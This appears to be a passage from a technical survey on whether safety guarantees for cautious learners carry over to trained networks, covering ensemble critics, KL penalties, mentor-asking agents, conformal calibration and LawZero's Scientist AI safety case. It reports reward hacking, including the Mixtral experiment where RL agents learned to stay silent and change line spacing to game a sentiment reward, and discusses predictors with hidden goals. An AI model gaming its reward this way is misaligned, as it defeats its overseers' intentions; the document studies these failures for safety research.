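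Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random logs and simple linear critics. They excluded runs in which learning would diverge and found a bonus for at least one action in 221 of the remaining runs. On robot locomotion tasks, four critics with a shared LCB target did worse than a single critic. In mazes with a four-legged robot, shared targets failed completely. With separate targets, an ensemble of 64 scored 72.6 on one large maze, compared with 46.8 for an ensemble of four and 39.6 for the best earlier method in their comparison.

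GEM's critics still share a target, which is the reward plus the discounted output of a single separate value network. The 2022 theorem does not cover this case, because the target does not subtract a standard deviation. But if the value network is wrong about the next state, every critic learns the same error, so their disagreement does not reveal it.

Suppose the critics' shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and each critic's separate error has a standard deviation of 0.3. Their disagreement reflects only the separate errors, so the learner estimates its uncertainty as 0.3. With λ = 2, it subtracts 0.6, and the lower bound is too high about 28% of the time instead of the expected 2.3%. Adding more critics of the same kind barely changes this, since only the separate errors average out.

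### Choosing among a thousand candidates

Even if the bound for each action is correct, it can still fail when the learner picks the highest-scoring of many actions. At each step, GEM samples 1,024 candidate actions, adds one fixed proposal (the centre of its policy's most probable cluster of actions), and takes the candidate with the highest score. It scores candidates in parallel, so scoring takes 1.33 milliseconds for 2,048 sampled candidates, compared with 1.25 for one.

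For N errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is at most

σ√(2 ln N).

With 1,024 candidates, this upper bound is about 3.7σ, while the actual average for independent normal errors is around 3.2σ. Wang and colleagues point out that the bound also holds for correlated errors. Neighbouring candidates share much of their error, so the real effect may be smaller.

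A fixed penalty does not grow with the number of candidates. If λ = 2 and every candidate has the same σ, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Even after the penalty, the winner's score is about 1.2σ too high on average. If every candidate were one σ worse than the demonstrated action, at least one would usually have a penalized score above the demonstrated action's true value.

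Each bound at λ = 2 has a 2.3% chance of being too high, but among 1,024 independent bounds at least one almost certainly is. Limiting the chance of any bound being too high to 5% would require a λ of about 3.9 for a single decision and about 5.3 across 1,000 decisions. GEM uses a λ of 1 or 3.5 regardless of the number of candidates.

The support term is a second defence, and it worked fairly well in the tests. Increasing the number of sampled candidates from one to 2,048 raised the average score from 66 to 73, with most of the gain by 64 candidates, while low-support choices rose only from zero to 0.55%. Removing the LCB penalty at 1,024 candidates lowered the average by only two points, although one maze score fell by 37. These averages are rough, since on one maze the same system scored 59 in the main benchmark and 154 in the runs that tested its components.

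GEM's support term compares candidates only with one another. It subtracts the current candidates' average log-likelihood from each candidate's log-likelihood, then divides by the standard deviation of those log-likelihoods. Log-likelihoods of −5, −6 and −7 therefore get the same support scores as −105, −106 and −107. If every candidate is far from anything in the logged data, the most familiar one still gets a high score. GEM has no rule for asking a mentor or falling back on the demonstrated action in that case.

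### What more computing power would repair

With unlimited computing power, the learner could compute the exact top set without samples, and an adversary could solve its problem exactly by trying every setting of its network. The limit on using separate critics is also largely computing power. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that 64 separate networks trained at about a sixth of the speed of four.

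Even an exact search covers only the models that the network can represent and the loss limit allows. If these exclude μ_E, the learner will correctly conclude that no allowed model predicts the disaster, but that conclusion will mislead it. The designers would still have to choose the prior and the limit.

An infinite ensemble would not give λ a meaning either. It would measure σ perfectly, but σ would still be the spread that the starting weights produce. Designers can check their bounds against held-out returns for actions in the log, but they can't check the bounds for other actions until someone tries them.

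Using more computing power to search more candidates can even make selection worse. Going from 1,024 candidates to a million raises the bound on the expected maximum error from 3.7σ to 5.3σ, while a λ tuned for the smaller number stays the same. The learner needs a penalty that is valid for all actions at once, as Γ is in the theorem. When actions are continuous, this requires an assumption about how quickly value can change between similar actions, which more computation cannot replace.

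## Whether the guarantees have carried over to deep learners

A guarantee proved for an idealised learner can matter for a trained neural network in three ways. The network may meet every condition in the proof, so that the theorem covers it. The theory may predict behaviour that experiments then find in networks, even if those networks don't meet the proof's conditions. Or engineers may borrow a method from the theory and find that it helps. Only a theorem that covers the network limits the chance of harm. A confirmed prediction is a reason to take the theory seriously, but a borrowed method may help for reasons unrelated to the proof.

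No deep network described so far meets the conditions of either the precedent theorem or the theorem for pessimistic value iteration. SPAR's scores are evidence that a borrowed method helps. The clearest confirmation of a prediction comes from a language model and concerns a failure.

### Charging an agent for departing from an imitator

Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning and charge it for straying from a reference policy, usually the same model before fine-tuning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy π and a reference β is

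KL(π‖β) = E_π[log(π(a)/β(a))].

With natural logarithms, the penalty is measured in nats. An agent that always takes an action the reference gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a penalty of 6.9 nats. If the reference never takes the action, the penalty is infinite. A limit on the total penalty therefore works as a deviation rule, because the agent can depart from the reference only as long as the total stays within the limit.

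The reference, however, is only an imitator of the people the developers trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that an agent can stay close to the imitator and still be far from those people. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because it has not seen enough to rule the action out. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty for diverging from it, yet the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

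In a preprint of the same title, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result for an imitator that averages over all computable policies and gives shorter programs more weight. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, let U be the agent's utility function, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program for x. For any value v below the best achievable, some policy is worth more than v and has a total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, of at most about Δ bits, where

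Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

Here ξ is the probability that the imitator's mixture assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant that covers the code for planning.

The proof uses the "same until E" construction from the precedent theorem. For every model of the demonstrator, the class contains another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that pursue U. The second model's program is at most Δ bits longer, so until E happens its weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times the first model's. Once E has happened, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to pursuing U. If Δ is 30, switching to U adds at most 21 nats in total to the agent's divergence from the imitator, whether the agent then acts for a hundred steps or a million.

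"Same until E" models protect Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent because it judges each action by the worst forecast for that action. But when an imitator averages forecasts instead, the same kind of model makes the penalty for departing from the demonstrator small enough to accept.

More demonstrations barely improve the bound. They affect it mainly because simple events occur during them, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe budget can hardly grow either.

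The fault remains if the limit is on total variation distance instead of KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. According to the paper's analysis, only actions that maximise utility become more likely under this limit, even if the reference is the trusted person and not an imitation.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy with a low penalty exists, not that training will find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, on the grounds that designers rarely write down exactly what they want.

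### The Mixtral experiment

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and served as the reference policy. A separate model rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

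Each agent's network was designed so that the agent could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The researchers had first tried a fixed penalty per token, the usual practice, but could not tune it. The agent either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered or never learned anything. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

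The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could use enough at the start to establish this pattern, after which staying silent used few more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on the same pattern and had moderate success.

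A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people it imitates.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the teacher that had departed less from the reference:

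| Comparison | Teacher with the smaller budget judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| No fine-tuning against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are between two and five percentage points. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, although the average budget used per token had fallen. Low budget use per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving like its reference.

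This experiment confirms part of the prediction, since the reward-seeking agents amplified a simple behaviour, silence, that the imitator could not rule out. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple because it maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify this, because silence is simple for other reasons. The agents also changed course without waiting for an unprecedented event.

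### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

The proposed remedy replaces the reference policy with the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. Suppose three equally plausible models give an unusual action probabilities of 0, 0 and 3%. Their average is 1%, so an agent regularised to the average can take the action with certainty at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The minimum is zero, so an agent regularised to the pessimistic imitator cannot take the action under any finite KL limit.

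Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The guarantee holds while the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, because the minimum is then never above the demonstrator's own probability. The agent's divergence from the minimum is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any budget that limits divergence from the minimum also limits divergence from the demonstrator.

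The guarantee completely rules out only things the demonstrator never does. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can still be certain to do something that the demonstrator does once in 22,000 times. The minimum probabilities may also add up to much less than 1. There may then be no policy that fits the budget, and the agent has to stop and ask.

Nobody has tested the pessimistic imitator with a trained network. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot, because nobody yet knows how to approximate it with feasible computation. They think an ensemble might be a step towards an approximation, but when a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that its members cover every relevant part of the posterior. The Mixtral results support the prediction that the ordinary KL penalty fails, but they provide no evidence about the pessimistic imitator.

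### When trained agents ask a mentor

Several groups have borrowed the idea of asking for help but not the theory's rule for deciding when to ask. In the CoinRun game, Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin is always at the far right, then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help. They tested five signals for when to ask, each on 1,000 levels. All five were based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action, measured for example by the probability of its most likely action. The five did about equally well, better than no help but clearly worse than asking equally often at random moments.

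The agents that used these signals mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there. Deep SVDD, which detects unusual inputs, did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen, but it only roughly matched asking at random. Random requests come early as well as late, so the expert can put the agent on course before it goes wrong.

The researchers showed that a much better rule was possible by training a policy on the test levels themselves, which a real designer could not do. At each step, the policy chose between the agent and the expert. When its input was the raw screen, it chose the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise. When its input was only the agent's internal representation, it chose the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps without, because it had learned to do so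 near ledges. Both versions outperformed the expert acting alone.

The pattern was similar on a larger scale. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. Because the agent had no access to the expert during training, they chose the threshold for asking by using the trained agent in place of the expert and a deliberately under-trained copy in place of the agent.

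In tests by Danesh and colleagues, no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random with a tuned frequency beat more elaborate methods in several of them. Scores based on the agent's confidence in its actions significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Policies trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better in 10, so methods using the available signals still had a lot of room to improve. The experts were programs, and the tests excluded environments where the stand-ins did not match the test conditions well enough.

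Asking a mentor helps trained agents, but the usual signals of uncertainty are often a poor guide to when they should ask. The success of random asking does not show that it is safe where one mistake is irreversible, because an agent that asks on a random 20% of steps will face a single dangerous decision alone 80% of the time. These agents also did not learn from the expert's answers, so the experiments cannot test whether requests become rarer safely, as the theorems require.

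EnsembleDAgger, a method from robotics, is closer to the deviation rule. Several networks imitate an expert, and the robot follows their average action only if it is close to the expert's and the networks' disagreement is below a threshold. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, points out that this threshold is hard to set in advance because nobody knows how much the networks will disagree after training. His method trains the networks to keep every member's action within the threshold of the expert's, without letting them all become identical. This makes the threshold meaningful in demonstrated states, but training cannot impose the condition elsewhere.

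Kobayashi also found that handing over control can be dangerous, because a human reacts late and a sudden change of command can make a moving robot lose its balance. The theorems about asking a mentor for help assume that the mentor can take over within a single step. To avoid sudden changes, CubeDAgger blends the candidate actions instead of switching between them. A real robot using it learned to scoop up balls from 30 minutes of interaction with a person.

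### Conservative training before online learning

After training on its log, a system may continue learning from new experience. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a more cautious first stage can make the second stage worse. They trained the 14-billion-parameter language model Qwen3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method with a coefficient that keeps the model near a reference policy. They then trained each resulting version on mathematics problems, rewarding it with the average score from three learned reward models, and compared that score with the share of correct answers.

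The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with the coefficient, from 31.1 at 0.31 to 43.0 at 1.00 and 145.8 at 2.38.

This is weak evidence for a general effect, because three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The coefficient also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment varied two kinds of caution at once. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that strong caution makes a model's answers less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots, but variety before the second stage was almost the same at all three settings. In their appendix, they also derive the opposite relationship between the coefficient and variety from the one in the main text.

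The damage measure is also fragile. It divides the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adds up the amounts by which the first ratio exceeds the second, ignoring steps where the difference is negative. The difference was negative most of the time, and in the least cautious run it reached about minus three million. This could happen if the first batch had no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by almost zero. Such accidents may partly explain the order of the three results.

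The experiment also does not test an LCB critic, because the learner maximised the average of the reward models and subtracted nothing for their disagreement, which was greater at higher coefficients. The narrower lesson is plausible: a theorem about a policy trained on a fixed log stops applying once the policy starts changing to pursue a different reward, however cautious it was at the start.

### Conformal calibration

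Conformal calibration gives a frequentist guarantee that does apply to a trained network, because it assumes nothing about how the network works. Suppose a critic predicts the return that follows each demonstrated action. The designer takes 99 records that the critic has not seen, calculates how far each prediction exceeded the actual return, and finds that the 95th smallest excess is 0.3. If the next case resembles the first 99, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is at most 0.3 with probability at least 95%. The prediction minus 0.3 is then a 95% lower bound on the actual return.

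The bound assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases would be equally probable in any order. A bad critic still produces a valid bound, but a wider one. The guarantee holds on average over cases, and the bound can fail far more often for an unusual kind of patient. A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 records.

A learner that departs from its demonstrator breaks exchangeability in two ways. The calibration records show the outcomes of the demonstrator's actions, but the learner must predict the outcomes of its own. It also chooses actions because their estimates are high, so the estimates for the chosen actions tend to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

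*Conformal Policy Control* calibrates how far a learner departs from a safe reference policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from that policy to decide how aggressively an untested policy may act, so that expected loss stays within a limit the user sets. Their guarantee holds for finite samples and does not require the user to choose the right model class or tune any settings. In tests ranging from question answering to the design of biological molecules, they report that safe exploration was possible from the first moment of deployment and could improve performance.

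Limiting how far a new policy departs from the baseline limits the risk of harm. Under the baseline policy, the chance of 999 harmless decisions followed by a harmful one is at most 1 in 1,000. If the last decision instead comes from a new policy that never makes an action more than ten times as likely as the baseline does, the chance is at most 1 in 100. If the new policy takes an action that the baseline never takes, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite and the bound gives no protection, so coverage matters here as well.

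Repeated updates make the problem harder. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes how each policy depends on earlier observations and also determines which observations come next. Reweighting the records by how much more or less often the new policy takes each action than the old one corrects for the difference between the two policies, but does not by itself account for this dependence.

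Another repair widens the bound after each update. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), a robot keeps a calibrated distance from others whose movements respond to its own. When its policy changes from π_j to π_(j+1), the planner increases this distance by

β_T × ‖π_(j+1) − π_j‖_∞,

where the second factor is the largest change in the policy and β_T limits how strongly such a change can affect the prediction error. If the calibrated distance is 2 metres, β_T is 5 metres and the policy changes by 0.1, the new distance is 2.5 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes a similar approach for controllers that keep a system within a safe region, since a threshold calibrated under one policy holds only for that policy.

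The designer has to know β_T, or at least a value that is not too small. This requirement plays the same role as local generalization in Plaut and colleagues' work, and it fails for the same kind of harm, where a small change in behaviour has an abrupt and unprecedented effect. Conformal methods thus provide the most direct theorem about trained networks, but the theorem relies on an assumption about departures that the designer cannot check with calibration data from the old policy.

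### LawZero's safety case

The most ambitious attempt to prove properties of a trained Bayesian system comes from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Its proposed Scientist AI would contain a predictor that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data would separate facts from reports, so that "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" is not treated as the same kind of evidence as a measurement. The ideal predictor would match P_n, the exact Bayesian posterior given the data. A guardrail would withhold any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount compared with giving no answer.

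Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to small probabilities. If the chance of harm is one in a million without the answer and one in 10,000 with it, the log-odds rise by 4.6, although the chance remains tiny. A model that predicts disaster can therefore block an answer even if it has very little posterior weight. This helps guard against unprecedented harm, but it may bring back the problem that some model predicts disaster for anything new.

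The argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is about hidden goals. A predictor trained by reward for the effects of its answers might learn to steer events, but LawZero's training would never select a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. The team also proves that P_n itself is neutral, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on how future outcomes are labeled, as long as relabeling them leaves the past and the prior unchanged.

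They then consider predictors that training produces before it reaches P_n. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, as judged by P_n, by more than a limit that the designers choose. They group predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random initial settings, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The theorem is that, at every step of training,

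P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The two-line proof is that the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most C × R, and the overall share is an average over bands, so it has the same bound. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. But the team says neither number can be computed directly in practice, and it argues that they are small without measuring them.

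The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the team's example, a chatbot causes widespread psychological harm only if a guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem does not assume independence, and networks often make related errors. If a single misconception produced all 10,000 errors, the probability could be close to 1%. The team acknowledges that its estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

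The team argues that C should be small because the training signal contains nothing about which predictors would cause harm. Training is therefore unlikely to search for harmful predictors, but it could still favour some feature that happens to be associated with harm. The proposed test is to train many predictors and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it.

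For readers who doubt the claim about C, the paper also gives a simpler result in the limit. If the predictor converges to P_n, and P_n behind the guardrail is safe enough, the trained system eventually is too. The second condition needs its own argument, because answers that are each acceptable can together greatly raise the odds of harm. For example, if each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add, together they multiply the odds by about 22,000.

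The theorem also uses P_n to assess danger throughout, so a predictor that copies P_n perfectly can count as safe even if the data were insufficient for P_n to reflect a hazard. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee.

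Much of the system that the theorem describes remains to be built. The safety case lists requirements for converting raw text into facts and reports but doesn't give a complete algorithm. It also rules out starting from an ordinary pretrained language model, although the team suggests using one for comparative experiments. An earlier overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the work as under way and calls one of its central steps an open problem: getting accurate answers about what would happen if the predictor gave a different answer from the one it would actually give.
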